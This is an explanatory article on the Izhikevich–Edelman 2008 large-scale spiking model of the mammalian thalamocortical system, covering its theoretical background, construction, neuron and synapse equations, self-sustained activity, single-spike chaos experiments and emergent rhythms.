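# The Izhikevich–Edelman large-scale model of the thalamocortical system (2008)

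## The authors, the thalamocortical system and the aim of the model

The Izhikevich–Edelman model is a computer simulation of the mammalian cerebral cortex and thalamus, with one million nerve cells and almost half a billion connections between them. Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, of The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, published it in March 2008 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), under the title *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*.

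The "mammalian" model combines long-range wiring from scans of a human brain, local wiring from the visual cortex of cats, and the electrical behaviour of cells recorded in rats. Izhikevich later presented the same model in a lecture called *Large scale model of the human brain* (2009), although only its large-scale anatomy is human. *Large brain simulations*, on acamedia.info, describes a different simulation, a 2005 run of a simpler model with as many neurons as a human brain.

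### Neurons, cortex and thalamus

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals on a tree of branching fibres, its dendrites, and sends signals out along another fibre, its axon. These outgoing signals are spikes, brief electrical pulses that occur in full or not at all. The axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses, most of them on dendrites. When a spike reaches a synapse, it triggers the release of a chemical that shifts the voltage of the receiving cell, towards firing if the synapse is excitatory and away from firing if it is inhibitory. In the 2008 model, one excitatory input typically moves the voltage of the cell body by less than a millivolt, so whether a neuron fires depends on inputs that arrive close together in time and on the same stretch of dendrite. A spiking model is a simulation that computes the time of every spike of every neuron, not just average firing rates.

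The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of grey matter, a few millimetres thick, on the outside of the brain. Anatomists divide it into six layers, numbered from the surface inwards, which differ in their cell types and connections. Layer 4 of the sensory areas, for instance, has many cells that receive input from the thalamus. A neuron with its cell body in a deep layer often has dendrites that extend into the layers above, so it can receive signals far from its cell body. The wiring among cell types and layers within a small patch of cortex is called the microcircuit.

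The white matter lies beneath the grey matter and consists largely of bundles of long axons. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, sort these bundles by destination. Some cross to the matching place in the opposite hemisphere, some connect two areas of the same hemisphere, and some run between the cortex and the thalamus, a group of nuclei (clusters of neurons) deep in the brain.

Most sensory signals pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, and every cortical area exchanges axons with at least one thalamic nucleus. According to Edelman and Gally, these two-way connections regulate arousal and help determine which sensory signals reach the cortex. A model of the cortex alone would therefore lack the main route for sensory input and the loop through which cortical activity affects that input. People can live nearly normally after losing the bundle of axons between the hemispheres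 to surgery, but animals cannot survive without intact connections between cortex and thalamus, which gives a rough idea of how much the loop matters. For these reasons, researchers commonly treat the cortex, the thalamus and the connections between them as one thalamocortical system.

### Edelman: selection, reentry and the dynamic core

Edelman worked in immunology before he turned to the brain. He shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on antibodies, in which he argued that the body produces a great variety of antibodies and then selects those that fit an invader, rather than designing one for each. *Darwin's neuroscientist* (Seth, 2014), a tribute by a former colleague at the institute, traces the ideas of variation and selection through the rest of Edelman's career.

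In neural Darwinism, Edelman's theory of the brain, selection acts on groups of neurons. According to *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition*, development before birth produces a varied anatomy, the "primary repertoire" of neuronal groups. Then, as the animal acts in the world, synapses change in strength according to how well their activity correlates with signals arising from behaviour, and this yields a "secondary repertoire" of groups that work. Edelman liked to say that brains do not work with "logic and a clock". On his theory, the brain has no central program to keep the separate groups and areas in step with one another, so something else must do this.

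Edelman's answer was reentry, the ongoing two-way exchange of signals between brain areas. He and Gally define it narrowly as one population of excitatory neurons stimulating another while being stimulated by it. An individual neuron does not have to receive a connection back from a neuron it stimulates. They distinguish reentry from engineering feedback, in which an error signal (the difference between the desired and the actual output) returns along a fixed path to correct the system. Reentrant signals travel over many paths at once and acquire their significance through experience.

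The anatomical part of this idea is well supported. Edelman and Gally report that most, but not all, of the bundles linking areas within a hemisphere that have been traced experimentally are two-way. MRI scans cannot settle the matter because they do not show which way an axon carries signals. The functional part is more contested. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* objects that reentry is so abstract that researchers have struggled to tie it to experimental results, and Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, mocked the whole theory as "neural Edelmanism". Seth thinks the jibe has lost force now that neuroscientists pay more attention to the dynamics of populations of neurons. That is a fair point, but their interest in populations is not evidence that selection occurs among them.

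Reentry has consequences that a modeller can look for. Edelman and Gally argue that the mutual exchange of spikes between areas naturally produces rhythms, can sustain patterns of firing over time, and probably underlies the slow, correlated fluctuations in blood oxygen that brain scanners detect across distant areas. A simulation with the right wiring ought to produce such effects without anyone programming them in.

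Edelman's account of consciousness builds on reentry. He and the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi proposed the dynamic core hypothesis, which *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* summarises. It holds that a group of neurons contributes directly to conscious experience only if it belongs to a large cluster that is both integrated and differentiated. The cluster is integrated if, within a few hundred milliseconds, its members interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. It is differentiated if its overall pattern of activity is selected, in less than a second, from a very large number of possible patterns. The dynamic core is a process rather than a fixed set of brain areas, so its membership can change.

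Anaesthesia shows why both conditions are there. The anaesthetic propofol drives the thalamocortical system into slow, highly synchronous oscillations. Its parts are still interacting, but they are all doing much the same thing, and on the hypothesis the loss of variety is what abolishes consciousness. (A crowd of unconnected neurons would fail the other way, with plenty of variety and no unity.)

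Large simulations were part of this programme from early on. According to an abstract in the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, formulating the hypothesis required large-scale computer models as well as new measures of clustering and complexity. The main text of the 2008 paper mentions neither reentry nor the dynamic core, but a summary of one of the institute's grants on Grantome, a database of research funding, lists "local and global reentrant connections" among the features that the new model kept from its predecessor.

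### Izhikevich: neurons that are cheap and realistic

Izhikevich, a mathematician by training, worked on a more practical problem. Anyone who simulates a network of neurons has to choose which equations govern each cell and how the cells connect. In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004), Izhikevich warned that a bad choice of either can produce results that have nothing to do with the brain. He compared eleven neuron models by how many of 20 known firing behaviours each can reproduce and how much arithmetic each needs to simulate a millisecond. The behaviours include firing in bursts, firing more slowly under constant input, and firing when inhibition ends.

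The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron required the least computation of the models compared, about four operations per millisecond of simulated time. Its voltage builds up with input, leaks away, and resets on reaching a fixed threshold. It cannot burst, and Izhikevich thought there was "no excuse" for using it in simulations except to keep the mathematics tractable. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952, which describes the sodium and potassium currents through the cell's membrane, was among the most demanding. It can produce all 20 behaviours when suitably tuned, but requires 1,200 operations per millisecond.

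Izhikevich's own model, from 2003, has two variables and four adjustable parameters. It aims only to reproduce a neuron's firing, without representing each current. It too can produce all 20 behaviours, each with its own parameter setting, and it needs 13 operations per millisecond of simulated time. Simulating one second of activity in a million neurons, each treated as a single unit, therefore takes 13 billion operations instead of 1.2 trillion.

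The ninetyfold saving somewhat overstates the simple model's advantage. Much of it comes from the time step, since the comparison advances the simple model a full millisecond at a time and the Hodgkin–Huxley model only a tenth of a millisecond. Per step, the ratio is closer to nine to one. The 2008 simulation used steps shorter than a millisecond, so it lost part of the saving. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also has a scientific advantage, because its quantities correspond to things a physiologist can measure. Izhikevich himself recommended it for studying how a cell's behaviour depends on those quantities.

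### What the authors wanted from it

Izhikevich and Edelman wanted to learn how processes in synapses and neurons combine to produce the collective behaviour of the brain. They worked from the bottom up, building the anatomy and physiology into the model and then observing what activity emerged. In the grant summary, the institute's researchers proposed to study the model as a neurophysiologist would study an animal, and to compare its simulated electrical and scanner signals with human recordings. At that stage they had reproduced only sleep-like activity and expected a long search for settings that would produce other states. The 2008 paper describes the work as still at the stage of calibration and validation.

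The authors imagined giving a later, more complete model strokes and tumours, wiring it from scans of patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease to see what altered connections do by themselves, and changing the neurons' parameters to mimic drugs. The trade-off just described complicates the last of these uses. Many drugs act on particular channels or receptors, and if a drug targets one of the membrane currents that the simple neuron lumps together, someone must first work out how the drug changes the parameters.

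Izhikevich and Edelman started with the thalamocortical system because, they write, it is "necessary for human consciousness". The last use they list for the model is testing hypotheses about how perception and consciousness arise, which they say may "eventually" be possible.

Izhikevich and Edelman give no argument for the claim that the thalamocortical system is necessary for consciousness, but researchers outside Edelman's school held similar views. Tononi's own theory took as a starting fact that the thalamocortical system generates consciousness and the cerebellum does not, although the cerebellum has more neurons. Baars et al. (2013), who work from a rival account, global workspace theory, also place the conscious side of perception, thought, imagery and working memory in a core formed by cortex and thalamus. Even if a brain cannot be conscious without a working thalamocortical system,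 it does not follow that a thalamocortical system by itself, let alone a simulation of one, is conscious, and the paper does not suggest that it does.

### Earlier models

Izhikevich and Edelman cite three papers as examples of anatomically detailed models of the cortex. In two papers from 1997, Erik Lumer, Edelman and Tononi simulated a thalamocortical system to study how fast synchronous rhythms arise, then disturbed the timing of spikes to find out what the synchrony does. The third paper, Markram (2006), describes the Blue Brain Project, which IBM and the Swiss university EPFL had launched in July 2005.

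Henry Markram's plan prioritised detail over size. The first target was a single column of rat cortex, about half a millimetre across and 1.5 millimetres high, with some 10,000 neurons. Each neuron would have a realistic branching shape and Hodgkin–Huxley-type channels. The most advanced model of this sort until then had 3,650 neurons, each made up of about 100 compartments (pieces with their own voltage). Markram dismissed networks of simplified point neurons, arguing that there are always many ways to engineer a function and no way to tell which one the brain uses. The neurons in the 2008 model are not simple points, since their dendrites have their own compartments, but his objection still partly applies because their equations reproduce the firing of real cells without reproducing the currents behind it.

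That short list omits two other forerunners. One is the institute's 2004 model, by Izhikevich, Joseph Gally and Edelman, which had 100,000 spiking neurons. Its axons had realistic delays, and its synapses changed by spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a rule by which a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on which of the two neurons it connects fires first. Under this rule, the neurons organised themselves into groups that repeatedly fired in the same sequence, with millisecond precision but not simultaneously. Izhikevich called such activity polychronous.

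The other is Hill and Tononi's *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system* (2005), which covered parts of two visual areas and the thalamic nuclei that serve them. The model had more than 65,000 neurons, according to *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels*, and millions of connections. Because its neurons included several distinct membrane currents, Hill and Tononi could show that a greater potassium leak was enough to switch the model from waking to sleep, and could identify which currents began and ended each slow wave.

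Izhikevich and Edelman held that earlier detailed models had concentrated on microcircuitry and local dynamics and had not incorporated multiple cortical regions, connections between those regions, and synaptic plasticity. This is too strong if each feature is considered separately, because Hill and Tononi had two connected areas, the institute's 2004 model had plasticity, and Markram's plan included plasticity rules for the column. The claim is much more accurate when applied to the combination of all three in an anatomically detailed model. The largest difference was coverage. Hill and Tononi simulated portions of two areas and Markram a tiny part of one, whereas the 2008 model included every area of the human cortex. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, a later review, calls it the first attempt to reconstruct the whole cortex.

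## How the model was built

To cover every area of the cortex, Izhikevich and Edelman used diffusion tensor imaging (DTI), an MRI method that measures how water diffuses in each small block of tissue. They took from it the shape of the cortical sheet and the layout of the white matter that connects its parts.

### Long-range wiring from human scans

Water moves more easily along a bundle of axons than across it, so the direction of easiest diffusion indicates which way the bundle runs. A tracing program starts at one point and follows these directions from block to block. The algorithm, TensorLine, also takes into account the path's previous direction, which helps it continue through blocks where diffusion has no clear direction. Izhikevich and Edelman used two sets of scans, one of Izhikevich's own brain and one from researchers in Utah and Wisconsin.

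Izhikevich and Edelman took the coordinates of the cortical surface, including its folds, from the scans and placed the cell bodies there. They used the traced paths to route connections between neurons in different areas. But a single block of scanned tissue contains many axons, so DTI can suggest which regions are connected but not which cells. They also acknowledge that their scans inevitably missed small bundles.

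A million neurons spread over a full-sized human cortex would be very sparse. To bring the density closer to that of real cortex, Izhikevich and Edelman divided all distances by four, which preserved the proportions and left a cortex 40 mm across. This made the surface area 16 times smaller and the neurons 16 times denser. The human cortex has roughly 16 to 20 billion neurons, at least 16,000 times as many as the model, so the shrunken cortex still has only about a thousandth of the human density.

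A spike took up to 20 milliseconds to travel along a fibre, depending on the fibre's length. These delays affect which spikes can act together on the same cell. If a nearby neuron and a distant one both connect to a cell, their spikes arrive at the same moment only when the distant neuron fires first.

Apart from the thalamus, the model has no structures below the cortex, such as the cerebellum or basal ganglia. It does simulate two chemical systems of the brainstem, one that releases dopamine in response to reward and one that activates the cortex with acetylcholine. It does not simulate the brain's development, except that activity adjusts the strength of synapses.

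### Local wiring from the cat

Izhikevich and Edelman based the model's microcircuit on a map of area 17, the cat's primary visual cortex, that Tom Binzegger, Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin published in 2004. To make the map, they reconstructed individual labelled neurons in three dimensions and estimated how many synapses each type of cell forms with each other type in each layer. These estimates rest largely on the assumption that axons connect to nearby dendrites in proportion to their abundance.

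The map classifies cells by shape, by the layer of the cell body and, for some excitatory cells, by the layer the axon mainly runs to. For example, it divides layer 5 pyramidal cells into those with axons that go up to layers 2 and 3 and those with axons that stay in layers 5 and 6. Including thalamic cells, there are 22 types.

| Location | Cells | Types | Behaviour or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, excitatory | Pyramidal cells (layers 2/3, 4, 5, 6) and spiny stellate cells (layer 4) | 8 | Regular spiking: firing slows under constant input |
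| Cortex, inhibitory | Basket cells (layers 2/3, 4, 5, 6) | 4 | Fast spiking: high rates with little slowing |
| Cortex, inhibitory | Non-basket cells (layers 2/3, 4, 5, 6) | 4 | Low-threshold spiking: can fire when inhibition ends |
| Cortex, inhibitory | Non-basket cells (layer 1) | 1 | Late spiking: a long delay before the first spike |
| Thalamus, excitatory | Thalamocortical cells, specific and nonspecific | 2 | Send signals to the cortex |
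| Thalamus, inhibitory | Interneurons, specific and nonspecific, and cells of the reticular nucleus | 3 | Inhibit other thalamic cells |

Izhikevich and Edelman gave every area of the cortex essentially the same microcircuit, with the layers of a cat's visual cortex. The model's motor cortex therefore has a thick layer 4, although real primary motor cortex has hardly any. The uniformity makes it easier to explain why two areas of the model behave differently, since the cause must lie mainly in their long-range connections. It also makes errors in the DTI data used for those connections more important.

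The model's thalamus is also based on the visual system. Its specific nuclei carry particular kinds of signal to particular areas and its nonspecific nuclei project more diffusely, but the branching and projections of all thalamic axons are based on those of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye. Data on the number of thalamic cells are also poor. *Engineering a thalamo-cortico-thalamic circuit on SpiNNaker*, a later paper about a circuit built for a computer designed to run spiking networks, kept the proportions of the 2008 model's specific nuclei. It described its own thalamic population as a loose estimate, because there were no definitive figures for the number of thalamic cells that belong to a column of cortex.

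### The neuron equations

The behaviour of the individual cells comes from Izhikevich's two-variable model, here in physical units:

C dv/dt = k(v − v_r)(v − v_t) − u + I

du/dt = a[b(v − v_r) − u]

When the voltage v reaches v_peak, the top of a spike, the program registers a spike and resets both variables:

v ← c, u ← u + d

In the first equation, C is the membrane capacitance, which determines how much current it takes to change the voltage. I is the current that arrives through synapses and from neighbouring parts of the cell. The resting voltage is v_r, v_t is the threshold for a sudden input when the cell is at rest, and k scales the product of the two bracketed terms. The recovery variable u represents the combined effect of the slower membrane currents.

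The product in the first equation generates the spike. The values C = 100 picofarads, k = 0.7, v_r = −60 mV and v_t = −40 mV suit a pyramidal cell from rat visual cortex. With these values, and with u and I at zero, the voltage at −50 mV falls towards rest at 0.7 mV per millisecond, because one bracket is positive and the other negative. At −30 mV both brackets are positive and the voltage rises at 2.1 mV per millisecond, and at 0 mV it rises at 16.8 mV per millisecond. This accelerating rise is the upstroke of the spike, and the reset replaces the downstroke.

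The second equation describes how u changes between spikes. The constant a determines how quickly u responds to the voltage, and b determines how strongly and in which direction. After a spike, the voltage resets to c, and d is added to u. Because a higher u holds the voltage down, a large d makes each successive spike harder to produce, and firing slows. A high c leaves the cell close to firing again, which favours bursts. Izhikevich and Edelman chose different constants for different types of neuron.

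Unlike these constants, the firing threshold changes with u and I. At any moment it is roughly the voltage above which the right-hand side of the first equation becomes positive. With the numbers above and no input, the threshold is −40 mV when u is zero. It rises to about −37 mV if recent firing has raised u to 50 picoamperes, and drops to about −45 mV if inhibition has lowered u to −50 picoamperes, which can happen in cells with a positive b.

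Real neurons behave similarly. In Izhikevich's example, a brief pulse raises a cell's voltage by 10 mV without making it fire, but an identical pulse does make it fire after a short inhibitory input. Tonnelier (2014), in *Threshold Curve for the Excitability of Bidimensional Spiking Neurons*, describes the threshold of two-variable models as a curve, with a different critical voltage for each value of the recovery variable. The fixed value v_peak, typically around +50 mV in the 2008 model, applies only after the spike is well under way.

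Hodgkin–Huxley models have no such reset. In the original version, one equation gives the voltage and three others follow the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels, so the currents produce the whole shape of the spike, including the downstroke. Models of other cells need more equations for additional channels, and *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* puts the number of known ion channel types at over 300. The neurons in the 2008 model produce a voltage and individual spikes, not firing rates, as the same review mistakenly states.

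The two equations can predict spike times accurately even though they leave out the currents. Izhikevich tuned them to a pyramidal cell from rat motor cortex, then gave the cell and the equations the same fluctuating input. The equations predicted more than 90 per cent of the cell's spikes, often to within a millisecond. This is good evidence that two variables can be enough for one cell in a slice of tissue, but weaker evidence that they are enough for a network in which one set of constants represents a whole type of cell. Cells of the same type vary, and cortical inhibitory cells in particular may form a continuum rather than a few distinct classes.

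### Dendrites with their own spikes

Each model neuron consists of a cell body and dendritic compartments, and every compartment has its own copy of the equations. A dendrite has at least one compartment in each cortical layer it reaches, so an input to the top of a deep neuron's dendrite arrives at a different compartment from an input near the cell body. During set-up, the program added compartments so that none had more than 40 synapses. A neuron with 500 synapses therefore needs at least 13 compartments. The full model has tens of millions of compartments.

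An excitatory input usually raises the voltage of its own compartment by less than 10 mV, and most of that is lost on the way to the cell body. But the compartment can also produce a spike. If its threshold is 20 mV above rest, as in the example above, and each strong synapse contributes 6 or 7 mV, one or two inputs fade away, but three or four arriving together can set off a dendritic spike. This spike is much larger than the inputs that caused it, and it can travel to the cell body and make the neuron fire once or in a burst. If the same four inputs arrive at four different compartments, none reaches threshold, and only four small voltage changes reach the cell body.

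Spikes also travel from the cell body back into the dendrites, where they can trigger further dendritic spikes. Background excitation and inhibition affect all these events, so the figure of three or four is only approximate.

Physiologists have disagreed about how neurons combine their inputs. One view is that inputs from the whole dendritic tree simply add up near the start of the axon. Another is that inputs first combine within branches, each of which may produce its own spike, and the cell then combines the branches' outputs. Izhikevich and Edelman built something close to the second view into their model, so its neurons respond to where inputs arrive as well as how many there are. A simulation with single-point neurons would not capture the effect of location.

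### Synapses that change

The synaptic current in a compartment is the sum of four currents, each named after the receptor type that produces it. AMPA and NMDA receptors respond to the transmitter glutamate and excite the cell. AMPA currents last a few milliseconds, while NMDA currents last much longer and flow strongly only if the receiving membrane is already partly excited. GABA_A and GABA_B receptors respond to GABA and produce fast and slow inhibition, respectively.

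The strength of a synapse also depends on how recently it was active. In the model, a factor x multiplies the strength of each synapse and drifts back to 1 between spikes:

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ

Each spike of the sending neuron multiplies x by p. If p is below 1, the synapse weakens with use (depression), and if p is above 1, it strengthens (facilitation).

If p = 0.6 and τ = 150 milliseconds, the first spike acts at full strength and reduces x from 1 to 0.6. Over the next 50 milliseconds x recovers to 1 − 0.4e^(−50/150), or about 0.71, so a second spike then would have about 71 per cent of the effect of the first, compared with about 95 per cent after a gap of 300 milliseconds. If p were 1.5 instead, a second spike after 50 milliseconds would have about 136 per cent of the effect of the first.

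Using one variable per synapse saves memory and computing time but makes the model less realistic. Some real synapses first strengthen and then weaken during a run of spikes, which a single fixed p cannot reproduce. The equation also sets no upper limit on facilitation. With p = 1.5 and τ = 150 milliseconds, x would keep growing if spikes arrived at regular intervals shorter than about 61 milliseconds. This has little effect on neurons that fire a few times a second, but it could matter during fast bursts.

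Lasting changes in synaptic strength follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). A synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the compartment containing the synapse spikes, and weakens if the order is reversed. Most models use the timing of spikes in the receiving neuron's cell body instead. Because a compartment can spike by itself, a group of synapses on one branch can strengthen one another's effect even when the neuron as a whole does not fire.

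These changes build up slowly, at a rate that depends on dopamine. Izhikevich devised this version of the rule in 2007 to deal with delayed rewards. An animal may receive a reward seconds after the spikes that led to it, by which time many other neurons have fired. Under the 2007 rule, a pair of well-timed spikes leaves a temporary trace at the synapse, and dopamine converts the trace into a lasting change if it arrives before the trace fades. The model had no task to learn in the 2008 paper's experiments, so they made little use of this part of the design, although STDP itself proved important for keeping the network active.

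The model fixes the long-term strength of all inhibitory synapses. In a living cortex, inhibition can adjust when excitation grows. In the model, inhibitory neurons can fire more when excitation grows, because the excitatory synapses onto them can strengthen, but their output synapses cannot.

### Running speed

Izhikevich and Edelman wrote the program in C and ran it on a cluster of 60 processors, each running at 3 GHz with 1.5 gigabytes of memory. The processors exchanged data through MPI, a standard system for passing messages between parts of a program on separate machines. Setting up the model took about ten minutes, and each second of simulated activity took about one minute to compute.

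The grant summary on Grantome gives a slower speed of ten days for one simulated hour with a million neurons, or four minutes per simulated second. At the published speed, a simulated hour takes two and a half days. The summary describes 30 machines with two 3 GHz processors each, so the number of processors does not explain the difference. It also lists less memory (60 gigabytes in total instead of 90) and a program in C++ rather than C. The summary may describe an earlier version of the software, but neither text explains the difference in speed.

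According to the summary, the program solved the equations with the Euler method, the simplest method for such equations, in steps of half a millisecond. At each step, it multiplied the current rate of change of every variable by the length of the step and added the result to the variable. Because of the conduction delays, the program also had to store each spike until it was due to arrive at its target.

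### About 500 synapses per neuron

The model has a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, or just under 500 synapses per neuron. Neurons in real cortex have thousands. The institute's separate 2005 simulation at the size of a human brain assumed 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, according to acamedia.info, which is 10,000 synapses per neuron. The 2008 model has about a twentieth as many per neuron and about a two-millionth as many in total. Izhikevich and Edelman made the reduction for computational reasons, and they acknowledge that it left their neurons with fewer synapses and simpler dendrites.

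Reducing the number of inputs to a neuron changes how it behaves even if the average input stays the same. If a cell has N independent inputs of strength w, all firing at the same rate, its average input is proportional to Nw and the variance to Nw². If a modeller divides N by 20 and multiplies w by 20, the average is unchanged, but the variance is 20 times as large and the typical fluctuation about 4.5 times as large. Multiplying w by only the square root of 20 would preserve the fluctuations but reduce the average to less than a quarter of its former value, so no single choice of w preserves both.

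These figures show why a result about the influence of a single neuron or spike may not carry over to a brain in which each cell receives 20 times as many inputs. They do not measure the error in the 2008 model, because real inputs are not independent, and dendritic spikes, short-term plasticity and STDP complicate the calculation. Later models of smaller pieces of brain avoided this trade-off by including neurons and synapses at full density.

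## What the model did when it ran

Izhikevich and Edelman ran the model without sensory input, so they first had to find a way to keep it firing. A model neuron fires only if something excites it, so a network that starts with no spikes stays silent.

### Firing without input

Izhikevich and Edelman started the network by making a few randomly chosen neurons fire. The activity died out within seconds, regardless of how many spikes they triggered or how strong they initially made the synapses. It also died out in larger networks of up to 10 million neurons.

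They then added miniature postsynaptic potentials, or minis, which are small responses to transmitter that a synapse releases at random, without a spike. Minis occur in living brains and in brain slices, and they may help keep real networks from falling silent. In the model, each synapse produced one mini per second on average, so a neuron with 500 synapses received one about every two milliseconds.

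The minis continued for 30 simulated minutes while STDP adjusted the excitatory synapses. If the authors switched them off before the 30 minutes were up, the firing faded, but more slowly the longer the minis had lasted. After the full 30 minutes, the firing no longer faded, and the network continued for another half hour with no input and no noise. The authors used its state at the end of that hour as the starting point for most of their other experiments. Only networks of more than 10,000 neurons could sustain their firing in this way.

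Izhikevich and Edelman attribute the change to polychronous activity, the repeating sequences of spikes that had emerged in the institute's 2004 model. Suppose a spike takes 8 milliseconds to travel from neuron A to neuron C, and 3 milliseconds from B to C. If A fires 5 milliseconds before B, both spikes reach C together and may make it fire. STDP then strengthens both synapses, so the same sequence is more likely to make C fire next time. The spike from C can combine with others to make another neuron fire, and so on down a chain. If enough chains feed into one another, activity can circulate indefinitely.

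This explanation fits the gradual lengthening of the activity, but the authors took it from their earlier, smaller models, and the main text reports no search for polychronous chains in the new one. Alternatively, plasticity may simply have strengthened the excitatory synapses overall while the inhibitory ones stayed fixed. Activity died out at every initial strength they tried, which counts against this, but not decisively, because learning produces a mixture of strong and weak synapses that the initial settings may not have included. A good test would be to shuffle the learned strengths among synapses of the same type, which would preserve the mixture but destroy the chains. The main text describes no such test. Other modellers have obtained self-sustained irregular firing in networks without STDP, so polychronous chains are not the only way to get it.

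### One extra spike

Without noise, two runs from the same state produce exactly the same spikes. Izhikevich and Edelman used this to do an experiment that would be impossible in an animal. They ran the model twice from the same state, but in one run they added a single spike in one pyramidal neuron in layer 2/3 of the frontal cortex.

The total electrical activity of the two runs looked similar for the first few hundred milliseconds, then diverged completely. The extra spike made some neurons fire when they otherwise would not have and made others miss a spike, and these changes spread to every neuron in the network. Removing a spike had the same effect. On average, the disturbed run took 400 milliseconds to differ from the original by one standard deviation, and the neuron's type and location made no significant difference. A single excitatory input to a cell body was a weaker disturbance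 that took longer to spread and often had no effect.

Such sensitivity to a tiny change in the starting conditions is a hallmark of chaos. Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure what it implied. Individual spikes might be too volatile to matter, so that only the statistics of firing do, or every spike might help determine the state of the brain and therefore the details of behaviour at any moment.

To support the idea that every spike counts, Izhikevich and Edelman cite an experiment published earlier in 2008 by Houweling and Brecht. They trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, and then stimulated one neuron at a time. The rats responded significantly more often than in trials without stimulation, but the stimulation produced a response in only about 5 per cent of trials. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019) point out in *Assessing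 the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* that the stimulation also consisted of about 14 spikes rather than one.

This experiment shows that a single cell can affect behaviour, but it doesn't test what happened in the model. Chaos turns one pattern of activity into another that looks just as ordinary, with no sign that a spike was added. To report a stimulus, a rat needs an effect it can recognise from one trial to the next. In *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks of integrate-and-fire neurons*, Bernardi and Lindner (2017) found that a simple readout of a large random network could detect the stimulation of one cell about as often as the rats did, if it gave slightly more weight to certain neurons. They used this bias to represent the rats' training. The rats' detection is therefore compatible with most individual spikes in the cortex being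 noise.

In the model, a spike in any neuron would be enough to change the network's activity, but in rats the effect also depends on which cell is stimulated. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that the effect of stimulating an excitatory neuron on detection was related to how that neuron responded to whisker stimulation.

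The strongest evidence that only the statistics matter comes from recordings in the barrel cortex of living rats. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those produced 28 more, and so on, the fourth step would produce over 600,000 spikes. That ignores inhibition and the overlap between targets, but it shows how quickly a disturbance could spread. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 mV independently of any stimulus, and concluded that the cortex probably encodes information mainly in firing rates. Precise timing could still work if many inputs arrived together and caused a large, fast rise in voltage, but such events were very rare in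 their recordings.

Knauer and Stüttgen looked directly for the effect on neighbouring cells. In two anaesthetised rats, they stimulated 17 neurons, one at a time, and recorded from 630 nearby units (sources of spikes, usually single neurons). Firing rates changed significantly in 50 units, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Thirty of the 50 changes were decreases. These preliminary results suggest a real but small effect on average firing rates. They don't contradict the model, because the timing of every spike could change while the averages stayed the same.

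The absence of noise and the small number of synapses might have exaggerated the model's sensitivity in the 2008 experiment. The best check on both is *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019). It used a far more detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, or more than 1,100 per neuron. When the model's noise was switched off, one extra spike again made the network diverge, as did a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

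Two runs from the same state diverged even faster with noise on, mainly because synapses sometimes failed to release transmitter when a spike arrived and sometimes released it without one. The lack of noise in the 2008 experiment therefore did not cause the sensitivity, but it did make one spike look unusually important, because in a noisy network the same spike is one of a vast number of disturbances.

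The effect of the synapse count is harder to judge. So few inputs can set off a dendritic spike in the 2008 model that one more or less can easily decide whether it occurs. But Nolte and colleagues found that neurons with more inputs diverged faster, which suggests that having too few synapses could also slow divergence. The sensitivity seems robust, since it also appears in a model with more than twice as many synapses per neuron, but the figure of 400 milliseconds is less certain. Izhikevich and Edelman also found that larger networks diverged faster, although they did not study this in detail.

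Nolte and colleagues then gave their model thalamic input, using spikes other researchers had recorded in animals during whisker movements. They repeated this input 30 times, with different noise each time. Some neurons now fired at almost exactly the same times in every trial, although thalamic axons supplied only 7 per cent of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 and even fewer in the deeper layers. The connections within the cortex, which amplified noise when there was no stimulus, helped spread the reliable response.

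Real neurons can be reliable too. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the excitatory layer 4 neurons' spikes fell within millisecond-scale periods after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible.

When the cortex is active without a stimulus, the exact pattern of spikes is probably too fragile to carry much information, but strong input can make the timing of some spikes reliable enough to use. The 2008 experiment covered only the case without a stimulus. The recordings from rats suggest that real cortex is also extremely sensitive, so it seems unfair that *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* lists the model's extreme sensitivity among its shortcomings.

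### Rhythms and waves

During self-sustained activity, pyramidal cells and non-basket inhibitory cells fired irregularly, typically two or three times a second. Basket cells averaged 7 spikes a second in layers 2/3 and 4, 8 in layer 6 and more than 20 in layer 5, where the rate sometimes exceeded 60. Izhikevich and Edelman compare these figures with recordings from the motor cortex of awake rabbits, where pyramidal cells also fire slowly and layer 5 basket cells fire fastest. They write that the model's basket cells fire "tens of spikes per second", but by their own figures this is true only of layer 5.

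The network as a whole produced slow rhythms, mostly in the delta range (1–3 cycles per second), which is typical of sleep, and the alpha range (about 10), which is typical of an idle human cortex. Nobody had built these frequencies into the neurons. Basket cells also produced strong gamma rhythms of 40 to 50 cycles per second, but only locally. Neighbouring patches of cortex were at different points in the cycle, so their peaks and troughs cancelled when the authors averaged the signal over an area about a centimetre across. This could explain why gamma is weaker in recordings from the scalp than from inside the brain.

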